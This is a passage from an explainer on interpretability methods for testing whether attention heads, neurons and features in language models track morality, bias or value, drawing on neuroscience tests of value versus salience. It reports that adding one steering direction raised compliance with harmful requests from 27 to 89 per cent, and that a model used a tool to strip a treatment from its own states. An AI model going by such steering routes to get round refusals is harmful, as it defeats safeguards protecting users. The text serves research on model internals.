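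The explanation is that nearly everything had a larger effect on the moral pairs. Averaged over all heads, effects were 1.5 to 2.3 times as large as on the control pairs in six of the seven base models, and 16 times as large in the seventh. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect on a pair by the sum of all heads' effects on that pair:

share of head h on pair i = |e_ih| / Σ_k |e_ik|

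Here e_ih is the change in score from patching head h, and the sum is over every head k in the model. Made-up numbers illustrate the difference this makes.

| | Moral pair | Control pair |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one head | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Sum of all heads' effects | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Share of the head | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The head's raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but its share is the same, so it has no special role there.

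In 11 of the 14 models, the head that stood out most still had a share 1.9 to 6.7 times as large on moral pairs as on control pairs. But the control pairs also had different endings, such as "is typically", and different answer words. In a pilot with the smallest Llama model, Liga and colleagues replaced the control pairs with normative pairs that ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words as the moral pairs. The average raw effect on the moral pairs was then 1.03 times as large as on the normative pairs, down from 2.25 times with the original controls. The large difference had therefore come from the wording or the descriptive content, not from morality in particular.

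Selection can also exaggerate a head's specialisation. If researchers choose the heads with the largest effects on some moral pairs, those effects will be partly due to chance and will overstate how specialised the heads are. Liga and colleagues chose ten heads in each model using the earlier pairs and tested them on the 227 new ones.

Heads chosen for moral pairs might do slightly better on new moral pairs than on normative ones because any two sets of phrases differ in vocabulary and topic. Liga and colleagues therefore selected heads on each set and compared their shares on both. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on half of the moral pairs had 1.04 times as large a share on the remaining moral pairs as on normative ones. Heads chosen on normative pairs had 1.01 times as large a share on normative pairs as on moral ones. Without "morally", the factors were 0.99 and 1.12, so heads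 chosen for etiquette, prudence and the like were, if anything, more specialised than heads chosen for morality.

### The same heads for theft and bad manners

On the new pairs, the ten chosen heads accounted for about the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for other normative pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the two shares averaged 1.00 over the 14 models (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Liga and colleagues had decided in advance that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 would count as no meaningful specialisation, and both intervals lie within that range.

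This is strong evidence against the moral interpretation of these heads. The cue-word interpretation also fails, because even without "morally" the heads' share was still four to five times that of ten random heads.

The models' preferences also depend partly on these heads. With "morally" in the prompt, replacing the heads' outputs with an average removed 23 per cent of the preference for the better version of moral pairs and 28 per cent for other normative pairs. Liga and colleagues then tested the models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark written by other researchers. Half describe acceptable acts, such as teaching a dog to shake hands, and half describe unacceptable ones, such as smothering a baby. Ablating the ten heads removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference in score between the two groups, while ablating ten random heads removed 1 to 3 per cent.

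The effect was less reliable when the models didn't have to produce a word like "good" or "wrong". Liga and colleagues labelled the two versions of a pair "A" and "B" and had the models choose one. In only six or seven of the 14 models, ablating the ten heads then did more damage than ablating any of the random sets. The heads may therefore help more with putting a verdict into words than with choosing between actions.

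These heads also seem to respond to more than judgments of conduct. Their share was about a fifth larger for normative pairs than for descriptive ones, but this difference may not come from the normative content, because the normative phrases were about people and the descriptive phrases were all about things. Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person through no merit or fault of their own, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads' share was the same for the added pairs as for the normative pairs, and 1.22 times their share for pairs about things. With "morally", their share for the added pairs was about halfway between their shares for the other two kinds. Three language models, rather than the human annotators, checked the added pairs.

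In the scaffolding report, heads like these might respond in the same way to a worker injured by the firm's negligence and a worker injured by lightning. They seem to distinguish good from bad in general, and the effect is somewhat larger when a person is involved. Many of the pairs also replace a pleasant word with an unpleasant one, such as "comforting" with "mocking", so the heads could partly be carrying the tone of the words.

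### What these heads read

Patching doesn't show which tokens a head attends to, so Liga and colleagues also recorded the attention weights. At the last token of the prompt, the chosen heads typically gave 28 per cent of their attention to "is morally", compared with 15 per cent for an average head. They also gave more attention than an average head to the words that differ between the two versions of the pair, and much less to the first token, where attention sinks usually are. These shares differed by no more than two percentage points between moral and other normative pairs.

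The heads therefore attend to informative parts of the prompt, but their attention weights don't show whether the matter is one of morality or etiquette. If the query-key part gave priority to moral content, the decisive words of moral pairs could have received extra weight, but they didn't. The measurement can't rule out a head that selects good or bad content of every kind, because the two versions of a pair never compete for attention in the same prompt.

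Instruction tuning changed each head's share only slightly. Liga and colleagues compared every head's average share on the earlier moral pairs between each base model and its instruction-tuned version, and found correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The size of the effects changed more. Summed over all heads, the raw effects fell by 33 to 48 per cent in three of the smaller models, while in the largest models they changed less and sometimes rose.

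This supports the view that pretraining largely determines which heads contribute to such verdicts. Zhou and colleagues' transplant of attention parameters had suggested the same for refusals. However, Liga and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models plain text to complete, without conversation formatting, so the heads' contributions might differ when the model answers a user.

### Features that follow one word

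The cue-word reading fails for the heads but is largely right for sparse autoencoder features. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that separate moral prompts from neutral ones, then exchanged the last word of the prompts. The table gives the average activation of 91 such features in one layer of the smallest Llama model.

| What the prompt is about | Ending | Average activation |
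|---|---|---|
| A moral matter | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Another norm | "morally" | 0.108 |
| A neutral matter | Its own neutral ending | 0.001 |
| A neutral matter | "morally" | 0.096 |
| A moral matter | "typically" | 0.007 |

The last two rows show that these features mostly detect the word "morally". A researcher who compared only the first and third rows would probably label them "morality". The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 feature dictionaries that Liga and colleagues tested. With "morally" at the end, descriptive phrases activated the features at 70 to 99 per cent of the level for moral phrases, so a remark about rain and the harvest activated them almost as much as one about cruelty. When the prompt instead began with "Morally speaking" and ended in "is", the features barely activated, so they respond to a moral word only when it comes right before the model's verdict.

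These dictionaries captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they could easily have missed features that respond to moral content. Other tests showed that the models do represent moral content. Given a few examples and then a prompt ending in "is a matter of", the models preferred a word that matched the annotators' standard 81 to 92 per cent of the time. In seven of eight models, removing a direction associated with moral words from the hidden state weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent and affected other pairs less or not at all.

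Information about the standard also passes through the ten chosen heads. A probe on their outputs identified which of the five standards a pair involved with 83 per cent accuracy, but a probe on ten random heads did just as well. Taken alone, the first result would have suggested a moral role for heads that treat moral and other norms alike.

### A confound that turned out to be wrong

The heads in the second audit are supposed to cause social bias. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, by S. M. Seefat Alam, examines the DiffHeads method for selecting them. The model plays a role that encourages it to choose between groups, and answers questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, either directly or after reasoning step by step. A response counts as unfair if it chooses a group and fair if it declines or hedges. DiffHeads scores each head by how strongly its output points in a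 direction derived from the response, and selects the heads that score highly on unfair responses but not on fair ones.

Alam suspected that these scores reflected response length. Choosing a group takes few words, while declining usually involves an explanation, so unfair responses tend to be short. To check this, Alam scored the same heads again, this time comparing long responses with short ones regardless of fairness. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.950, meaning that heads with high scores for unfairness tended to have low scores for length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was −0.768. Nine of Qwen's top ten "bias heads" were also among the ten heads most strongly associated with short responses.

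The relation to length also remained when Alam scored only the first 12 tokens of each response, used only direct answers, or weakened the role-play. The method seemed to have found heads for short answers.

Alam then changed the length of the responses. A model answered the same 60 questions under the two original prompts and two new ones, one asking for a detailed explanation and the other for one short sentence. The new prompts produced many of the long unfair and short fair responses that the original data lacked. Alam kept the same heads. The table shows how the heads' scores correlated with length and with the unfair label under each prompt.

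| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with "unfair" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Reason step by step | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Explain in detail | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| Answer in one short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

The relation between length and score was negative under one prompt, positive under another and almost absent under a third. If the heads tracked length, it should have had the same sign under every prompt. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in scores. Before running the experiment, Alam predicted that the heads would track length and not the unfair label. Alam reports that the predictions about the label failed.

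The apparent link with length came mainly from differences between the prompts. The choice of prompt explained 64 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 43 per cent for length and 27 per cent for the label. The prompts differ in wording, format and the position of the instruction, so it is unclear which of these the heads respond to.

### One response out of sixty

Ruling out length as the explanation doesn't show that the heads respond to bias, because Alam found that among the one-sentence answers, the unfair ones were almost exactly those that named a social group.

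| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 12 |

The correlation between the two properties is 0.95. The zero follows from the labelling rule, because the program marks a response as unfair only if it finds a group's name. Most of the short fair answers name no group because they reject the whole comparison, for example by denying that gender determines leadership.

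Suppose a head's score depends on both properties:

score = αB + βG + noise

B is 1 if the response is biased and 0 otherwise, and G is 1 if it names a group and 0 otherwise. If B and G were equal in every response, the formula would reduce to (α + β)B + noise. A head that responds only to bias (α = 0.6, β = 0) would then produce the same scores as a head that responds only to group names (α = 0, β = 0.6). The data would determine α + β, but not α or β separately. Statisticians call such numbers non-identifiable, and collecting more responses of the same kind wouldn't help.

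In Alam's data, B and G differ in a single response out of 60, so any attempt to separate them depends on that one response. Length and group names together explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores, length and the unfair label explained 55 per cent, and all three explained 56 per cent, so either property adds almost nothing once the other is included.

This also explains why further correlational controls couldn't have settled the question of length. The controls all reused data in which short fair responses and long unfair ones were rare. Correcting the scores for length would also have removed most of the difference between fair and unfair responses. A new experiment settled the question by producing the rare combinations. For group names, the labelling rule makes one combination impossible, so researchers would have to elicit or measure bias differently, for example by comparing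 the probabilities of fixed answers to the same prompt.

Ablating the heads doesn't reveal what they respond to either. Ablating the supposed bias heads didn't make the models less unfair in any of Alam's usable tests. One version of the method seemed to cut unfairness by 12.7 percentage points, but 31 per cent of that model's responses had become impossible to classify. Ablating heads chosen for the opposite label had a clear effect, changing 21 answers across the two models from fair to unfair and none the other way. A "fair" answer in these tests mostly means declining to choose, so these heads may support refusal more than fairness.

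Alam also found that randomly chosen heads are an unreliable comparison unless many sets are tested. Before any ablation, Qwen chose a group in 76 per cent of its classifiable answers. When Alam ablated random sets of ten heads, the figure ranged from 64 to 100 per cent across nine usable sets, so a researcher who tested only one set could have reported either a fall or a rise.

Minimal pairs avoid differences in response length but can have the same problem. If two sentences differ only in using "women" or "men", as in Yang and colleagues' gender test, the stereotype is present exactly when a particular word is.

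### Named values and described situations

Some components respond to the name of a value and others to situations in which people usually act on it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found both kinds in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though they studied hidden states and feed-forward neurons, not attention heads. They used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including achievement, security and benevolence.

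For each value, Han and colleagues collected a model's responses to users' questions, both with no instruction about values and with a system prompt that told the model to prioritise the value. Another language model marked which responses expressed the value. Within each condition, they subtracted the average hidden state of the responses that didn't express the value from the average of those that did. This gave an "intrinsic" direction for the condition without instructions and a "prompted" direction for the other. They then looked for neurons whose output lies mainly along what the two directions share or along what distinguishes them.

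Neurons on the prompted side tended to respond to definitions and keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security. Neurons on the intrinsic side responded more to situations. The achievement neurons, for example, were active when a text mentioned personal projects, effort or overcoming setbacks, even if the word "achievement" never appeared. The neurons common to both directions seemed to respond to more abstract ideas, such as institutional risk and safety. A language model wrote these descriptions after looking at examples, so they are suggestions about what the neurons detect.

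Han and colleagues also removed the overlap between the prompted and intrinsic directions and added what was left of each to the model's hidden states. Responses were more repetitive with the prompted remainder, where 20 per cent of two-word sequences were distinct, than with the intrinsic remainder, where 40 per cent were. For achievement, the prompted remainder repeatedly produced words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal".

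The prompted directions share a component that isn't specific to any value. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions. Adding their average to the hidden states made the model obey harmful instructions more often, raising the success rate on one set of harmful requests from 27 to 89 per cent. A researcher who compared prompts with and without "you value security" might therefore find a direction that partly represents obedience.

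So a response to the name of a value can be separate from a response to its usual circumstances. But effort and setbacks only accompany achievement, so a neuron that detects them responds to more than the keyword without necessarily responding to whether anything worthwhile was achieved.

A similar problem affects evidence that moral concepts have an organised structure inside models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters have a stable internal organisation of moral concepts or only mimic moral language. The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with about 200 short scenarios for each foundation. For comparison, it includes scenarios of the same form in which someone breaks a social convention.

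Yu and colleagues found a direction for each foundation by subtracting the average hidden state for the conventions from the average for that foundation. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base model with the clearest separation, a random post about a foundation scored higher than a random comparison post roughly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. All seven base models showed some separation for all five foundations, so the structure appears before post-training.

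They checked that the scenarios were similar in length and that the moral ones were not all more negative than the conventions. This rules out one shared cue, but the scenarios for each foundation could still have cues of their own. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, loyalty scenarios averaged +0.21, authority scenarios −0.19 and conventions +0.01. The foundations' scenarios also differ in topic. In an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one feature close to the authority direction responded to mentions of governments and national leaders. In a late layer, a feature close to the care direction responded to empathy and compassion. The first could be detecting political topics, and the second seems closer to a moral concept. But the features belong to different foundations, so comparing them doesn't show that either foundation's representation develops from keywords into concepts.

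Yu and colleagues also changed the models' answers to moral questionnaires by adding these directions to the hidden states. This effect doesn't show which property of a text normally activates the directions, because a direction for "texts about government" could also change how a model answers a question about authority.

### Could a value be a pattern?

All this assumes that a value lies behind the cues, which someone might dispute. People don't perceive cruelty directly either. A child learns the word from examples and recognises new cases by cues such as tears, pleading and the satisfaction of the person causing them. If a model learned an equally rich pattern from text, it might respond to cruelty in the only way anything can. Yu and colleagues take a related view, suggesting that the structure of human morality can emerge from the statistical regularities of language alone.

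The reply is right that responding to a value may require only responding to a sufficiently rich pattern, but not every pattern associated with a value is rich enough. A feature that is active after "the harvest is morally" fails to track morality on any account of it, because the phrase contains a moral word but raises no moral issue. People also reconsider calling an operation cruel when they learn that the screaming patient had agreed to it. A detector that still treated the screams as a sign of cruelty would have learned only part of the pattern.

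So the reply still depends on cases in which the cue and the value occur separately. If a model's response tracked cruelty through every change of wording, topic and circumstance that researchers could devise, there would be little left to distinguish a response to cruelty from a response to the pattern of cruelty. Whether the model has reasons for its response would still be an open question, but that question concerns the claim about judgment, not the claim about sensitivity. The two descriptions also fit equally well when the cue and the value always occur together in the data, but only because such data cannot test one description against the other.

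Liga and colleagues made one such test with 23 pairs of "twins". The twins in each pair describe nearly the same act, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. The harm and almost all the words are the same, but the first is a moral matter and the second a matter of prudence. Neurons that had seemed specific to moral cases affected both twins about equally, so they had mostly been responding to the situation. The models' answers did differ between twins. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt ending, the preference for the better version was stronger when someone else would bear the harm, and it was weaker in none. Something in these models therefore depends on who would get hurt, but no component that Liga and colleagues identified accounts for more than a small part of the difference.

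## Telling how good something is from how much it stands out

Suppose researchers had ruled out every cue word, and an attention head's scores still rose with the severity of an injury. The head might be responding to how bad the injury is or just to how much is at stake. Researchers could find out which by testing the head on texts with good news. A rescue should score very differently from an equally serious injury if the head measures how good or bad an event is, but about the same if it measures what is at stake. Neuroscientists have faced the same ambiguity in brain recordings and have a simple test for it.

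### A sign and a size

The test compares good, neutral and bad outcomes of equal size, such as winning £10, winning nothing and losing £10. Value has a sign. Salience, which here means how strongly something calls for attention, good or bad, has only a size. (This is not the same as statistical salience.)

| Outcome | Signal if it tracks value | Signal if it tracks salience |
|---|---|---|
| Win £10 | +1 | 1 |
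| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Lose £10 | −1 | 1 |

A real signal r may be a mixture. If v is the value of the outcome, we can write

r = a + bv + c|v|,

where a is the baseline, b the strength of the signed part and c the strength of the unsigned part. With r₊, r₀ and r₋ for the three responses,

b = (r₊ − r₋) / 2 and c = (r₊ + r₋) / 2 − r₀.

A neuron that fires 30 times a second for the win, 10 times for nothing and 26 times for the loss has b = 2 and c = 18, so it mostly tracks salience.

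An experiment that uses only rewards can't separate the two parts. When v is never negative, v and |v| are the same number, and the data determine only b + c.

The reward and the penalty also have to matter equally to the person. If she minds losing £10 more than she enjoys winning it, a pure salience signal will be higher for the loss, and b will come out negative. Comparing a big penalty with a small one avoids this problem because it needs no common scale for rewards and penalties. A salience signal is higher for the big penalty, while a value signal is lower.

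### Colours that used to pay

Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, showed that people's attention goes to things that used to earn them money. In 1,008 training trials, 26 participants searched for a red or green target. Each correct response earned 5 cents or 1 cent, with an average of 4.2 cents for one colour and 1.8 cents for the other. The participants then searched for an odd shape among six, unpaid and told to ignore colour. The target was never red or green, but on half the trials one of the other shapes was.

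The table gives average response times in milliseconds for this experiment and for a shorter version with 24 new participants, 19 of whom came back later for a second test.

| Training | No trained colour | Low-paying colour | High-paying colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,008 trials | 665 | 673 | 681 |
| 240 trials, double the pay | 667 | 675 | 682 |
| The same 240 trials, 4 to 21 days earlier | 614 | 624 | 630 |

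The high-paying colour slowed people by about 16 milliseconds, although it no longer earned them anything and was no more conspicuous than the other colours. The trained colours had no significant effect in a control group of ten people who trained for a flat fee.

People had repeatedly selected these colours in training, so the colours might draw attention out of habit and not because of their value. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* raises this objection and credits it to Le Pelley and colleagues. The flat-fee group partly answers it, since its members had selected the same colours just as often. *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture* gives a stronger answer by showing that colours which had signalled a high reward slowed people more than colours which had signalled a low one, even when training had never required anyone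 to shift attention to them.

The effect can fade. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (2011), the same three researchers found that a physically conspicuous distractor was more distracting if its colour had previously earned participants a high reward, but this extra distraction disappeared over several hundred unpaid trials. *Visual attention*, a recent review, still lists the influence of learned value among the field's debated topics.

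The value-driven capture experiments offered small and large rewards but no losses, so they don't show whether attention distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Attention that followed the amount at stake would have produced the same response times. Anderson (2021) lists pairings with both rewards and unpleasant outcomes among the past experiences that shape what people attend to involuntarily. If a colour that once signalled an electric shock draws the eye in the same way as one that signalled a large reward, attention is following salience rather than value.

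### Neurons for the very good and the very bad

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is a region of the parietal cortex that helps direct the eyes. Earlier experiments on monkeys had found that LIP neurons fire more when an eye movement will earn a larger reward, and some researchers concluded that the neurons encode the value of the movement. These experiments, like the colour experiments, used rewards.

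In 2012, Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson added penalties. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Olson was a professor, animals chose between pictures that stood for a big or small reward or a big or small penalty. They chose according to value, so they knew which pictures were good. But LIP neurons responded strongly to the pictures for both big rewards and big penalties, which is the pattern for salience. The university's account adds that other brain areas work out whether something is good or bad.

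Newsome, Glimcher and colleagues (2013) disputed the conclusion in *Comment on “In Monkeys Making Value-Based Decisions …”*. They found the salience result interesting but pointed out that it came from a brief interval at the start of each trial, while Leathers and Olson had drawn a conclusion about the whole trial. They also objected that the recordings from later in the trial lacked basic features of LIP activity that many laboratories had observed. If they are right, LIP could signal salience at first and value afterwards.

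Leathers's later *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain* (2015) makes a narrower claim about the early part of a decision. It compares LIP with the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Amygdala neurons fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as a value signal should. In a second experiment, the pictures looked so alike that the better one couldn't catch the monkeys' attention automatically, though the monkeys could still choose well. Leathers found that the reward then affected LIP only late and weakly, in no more neurons than expected by chance, while the amygdala still responded to it early. This supports the salience account of LIP's early response but doesn't fully answer the complaint about the later recordings.

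A single description may not fit all of LIP. *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice* (2022) reviews evidence that LIP has subdivisions with different roles. *Uncertainty modulates visual maps during noninstrumental information demand* (2022) reports recordings from 68 LIP neurons, which fired more for a certain reward than for none. When the chance of a reward was 50 per cent, their firing was above the midpoint of those two levels. Their firing therefore also depends on uncertainty, which is another quantity that doesn't indicate whether something is good or bad.

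### Where a head could put the sign

Attention weights cannot be negative, but this alone doesn't stop them from tracking value. Firing rates can't be negative either, and amygdala neurons signal a penalty by firing less. A head could likewise give bad things less weight than neutral ones. The table compares two made-up heads reading a medical file with three entries.

| Entry | Score, value head | Weight, value head | Score, salience head | Weight, salience head |
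|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Routine check-up | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Poisoning | −1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.42 |

The value head gives almost no weight to the poisoning, which would be a serious fault in a model that advises a doctor. The salience head attends equally to both important entries. Its output can still distinguish the good entry from the bad one, because the value vectors it copies from them can point in opposite directions. The query-key part would then handle the size of the value and the output-value part its sign, similar to the split Leathers proposed between LIP and the amygdala.

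The salience pattern requires more preparation in earlier layers than the value pattern. Suppose the hidden states of the three entries differ only along one good–bad direction u, so that x = x₀ + vu. For a fixed query q, with W_K as the key matrix and leaving aside the rescaling of hidden states, the score is

s(v) = s(0) + v (q · W_K u) / √d_k.

This is linear in v, so if the cure raises the score by 1, the poisoning must lower it by 1, and c is zero. A head can favour both only if earlier layers have also computed something like "a lot is at stake" and stored it along another direction.

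Researchers should therefore apply the test to attention scores rather than weights, because the softmax turns evenly spaced scores into unevenly spaced weights. The value head's scores give c = 0, but its weights give c = (0.67 + 0.09) / 2 − 0.24 = 0.14, which would wrongly suggest that the head also responds to salience.

### Expected success

Some researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of the brain's reward system for language models. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", where a neuron is one of the numbers in a hidden state. Their "value" is the probability that the model will end up with a correct answer if it continues from its current state:

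V(s) = E[r | s], with r = 1 for a correct answer and r = 0 for a wrong one.

An easy arithmetic problem about deaths in a mine has a high value in this sense, while a hard one about birthday presents has a low value.

To find the value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict success and then removed its inputs until less than 1 per cent of the hidden state remained. The probe still worked about as well. Before the model began its answer, the probe separated questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong with an average AUC of 0.67. The AUC is the chance that a question answered correctly gets a higher prediction than one answered wrongly, so guessing gives 0.5. Predicting from the question's length alone gave an AUC of 0.62.

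Setting the value neurons in layer 2 of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero, 1 per cent of that layer, cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent. When random neurons were removed instead, accuracy was 77.0 per cent. Removing the value neurons hardly reduced factual recall. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Removing neurons with such large activations could harm reasoning whether or not they carry information about success.

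Dopamine neurons respond to changes in the expected success. In the brain, dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward the animal expected. In the model, the corresponding quantity for a paragraph of reasoning is

δ_t = γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a paragraph that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9 has δ = 0.5, and one that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3 has δ = −0.6. One such neuron peaked at important steps in a solution and dipped at a logical mistake. A probe restricted to a small set of them predicted δ about as well as a probe on the full hidden state.

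This signal has a sign, unlike one that only marks that something important has happened. But Xu and colleagues measured how well the probe's predictions ranked paragraphs by δ, using only those with δ above 0.3 or below −0.3. A good ranking shows that there is a signed part, b, but not how large an unsigned part the individual neurons also have. Researchers could estimate the unsigned part by comparing large and small changes in the same direction. There are no negative outcomes for the value neurons to respond to, since the worst result counts as 0. In any case, these neurons are part of the hidden states that attention heads take as input, and the experiments don't show whether any head uses them to set its attention weights.

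### Good and bad zones

Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran a more direct test in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. To compute a valence direction, they averaged a model's hidden states over short passages about contentment, relief and similar feelings, then subtracted the average for passages about distress, dread and similar feelings. They also removed directions along which neutral passages varied.

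The model then wrote twelve short descriptions, six for each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Berg and Kaiser had the model process this text again while they added the valence direction, or its opposite, to its hidden states during the turns about one zone. They stopped adding it before asking which zone the model would continue in. The words were the same in every condition, so the model couldn't be responding to cheerful or gloomy vocabulary.

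The only trace left was in the cache, where a model stores the keys and value vectors of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Berg and Kaiser measured how the trace changed the choice margin,

m = log p(treated zone) − log p(other zone).

In one session with OLMo-2-32B, the full positive dose raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53, which multiplied the odds of choosing the treated zone by almost six. Across many sessions with this model, positive doses raised the margin, negative doses lowered it, and larger doses had larger effects, which is the pattern expected for value. Four of the other six models also showed a clear effect.

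A second question makes the test stricter. If the treatment merely made a zone stand out, the model might name that zone more often whatever the question. Berg and Kaiser therefore also asked which zone the model would avoid. With b and c for the signed and unsigned effects, the two changes in margin are

continue: bv + c|v|

avoid: −bv + c|v|.

Half the difference between them is bv, so the unsigned part drops out. By this measure, the valence direction in all seven models had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions, though in Qwen3-32B the effect came entirely from the "avoid" question. Directions for contrasts such as indoor versus outdoor had smaller effects in the five models with a clear valence effect, and some pushed the choice the same way at positive and negative doses.

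To find out how the model reads the trace, Berg and Kaiser combined the keys from a treated run with the value vectors from an untreated one, and the reverse. They found no consistent pattern across three models. Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, value vectors accounted for most of it in Qwen3-14B, and both contributed in OLMo-2-32B.

The Llama result matters for attention because a stored key can affect later processing only through attention scores. In that model, good or bad valence in the earlier text influenced the choice mainly by changing where heads attended. This is better evidence for a signed influence on attention than any of the studies of "value heads" and "bias heads". But the evidence is limited because Berg and Kaiser introduced the valence themselves and report no attention weights. The heads might have attended more to the pleasant zone, or to whatever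 matched the question. Repeating the test with treated keys alone and the "avoid" question would help separate a standing preference from a match with the question.

The valence seems to attach to the zone itself. When the text described visits by a person called Maya, treating her visits affected the model's choice about as much as treating the model's own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. The behaviour was nearly absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B and emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The valence direction hardly changed, so this training apparently connected an existing direction to choices.

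In another experiment, OLMo-2-32B had a tool that removed the treatment. It used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under a full negative dose, 4 to 5 per cent under positive doses and about 7 per cent under random directions. The treatment also changed the model's words, which may have prompted it to use the tool. Berg and Kaiser say their results don't establish that the models experience anything.

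### Attention maps and the parietal cortex

If attention weights worked like the brain's signals for priority, they might predict activity in the parietal cortex especially well. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tested this with four small image-captioning models. Each model divides its attention among 196 patches of a photograph, and the researchers used the resulting weights to predict brain activity in eight people who had looked at up to 1,000 photographs while in a scanner.

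The weights predicted activity in all four regions tested, but less well in the parietal cortex than in the early visual areas and two other regions of the visual system. Christian and colleagues had expected the reverse. Outside the early visual areas, the weights predicted activity better than a map of the picture's edges did, so they carried more than simple contrast.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the poor parietal result. The people in the scanner kept their eyes on the centre of each photograph and reported whether they had seen it before, whereas the models wrote captions. People who looked around freely to describe a picture might show a closer match. The result weakens the comparison between attention maps and a priority map in the brain but doesn't rule it out.

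The same study shows that agreement with people depends heavily on how similarity is measured. The two models that wrote captions with an older recurrent design had the maps that best matched where 49 other people looked, reaching 81 to 89 per cent of the agreement between one person and another. Yet these maps were almost flat, with attention spread over about 195 of the 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The measure compared only how the patches ranked, so tiny differences in weight counted as much as large ones.

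None of this tests for value, because the photographs weren't sorted into good, neutral and bad scenes. Even a close match with the parietal cortex would more naturally have suggested salience than value.

### Importance without goodness

A head that gives high scores to both cures and poisonings fails the sign test as a measure of goodness. It could still be an excellent measure of importance, since a threat can deserve as much attention as a benefit. By many moral standards, for example, a summary of the scaffolding collapse should lead with the broken spine because the injury is so bad. Someone looking for a model's values in its attention scores might therefore be wrong to expect higher scores for better things.

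But the salience pattern is weak evidence of a judgment about importance, because a head trained only to predict text could also attend more to cures and poisonings simply because they are rarer than check-ups. Researchers would need texts in which the important events are common and the unimportant ones are rare. In hospice records, for instance, deaths are common and visits from a juggler are rare. A head that responds to importance should attend more to the deaths than to the juggler, while one that responds to rarity should do the reverse.

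## Inspecting one attention head, step by step

Suppose a team reports that one attention head in a language model "gives priority to harm to people". The model reads short news items from a building site and answers whether each one is urgent. In the team's pictures of this head, thick lines run from the answer to words such as "dead". The head is invented and its numbers are illustrative, but the published experiments mentioned are real. The inspection begins with tests that need only a few hundred prompts and ends with one that requires training new models, so a wrong claim can be rejected with little work.

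### Step 1: List the rival explanations

At least four accounts of the head fit the pictures, and they make different predictions.

| What the head might do | Its attention scores | What its attention weights do to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to harm | Higher for harm, even in plain words | Change it when the harm changes |
| Give priority to alarming words | Higher for alarming words, even if nobody is hurt | Change it when the wording changes |
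| Read every item alike and copy whether anyone was hurt | About the same for all items | Very little, because the copied content makes the difference |
| Attend to whatever supports the answer the model is about to give | Higher for harm when the model is about to answer "urgent" | Very little, because the answer was already forming |

The last account is easy to overlook. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". Some heads then attend to the letter B, but perhaps only because the model is about to choose B. Gupta and colleagues therefore base their causal claims on experiments that change the model's activity.

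They also set pass or fail rules for their main tests in advance, and they list several that their results did not meet. The team should do both. If the head might respond to anything important, whether good or bad, the plan should include the sign test with good news.

### Step 2: Cross the harm with the wording

An alarming report of a death differs from a calm report of an ordinary day in both harm and wording. A factorial design separates the two by testing all four combinations of harm (present or absent) and alarming wording (present or absent).

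| Item | Harm | Alarming wording | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shock news from the site: the foreman is dead." | Yes | Yes | 3.0 |
| "Monday news from the site: the foreman is dead." | Yes | No | 2.1 |
| "Shock news from the site: the foreman is alive." | No | Yes | 2.8 |
| "Monday news from the site: the foreman is alive." | No | No | 1.9 |

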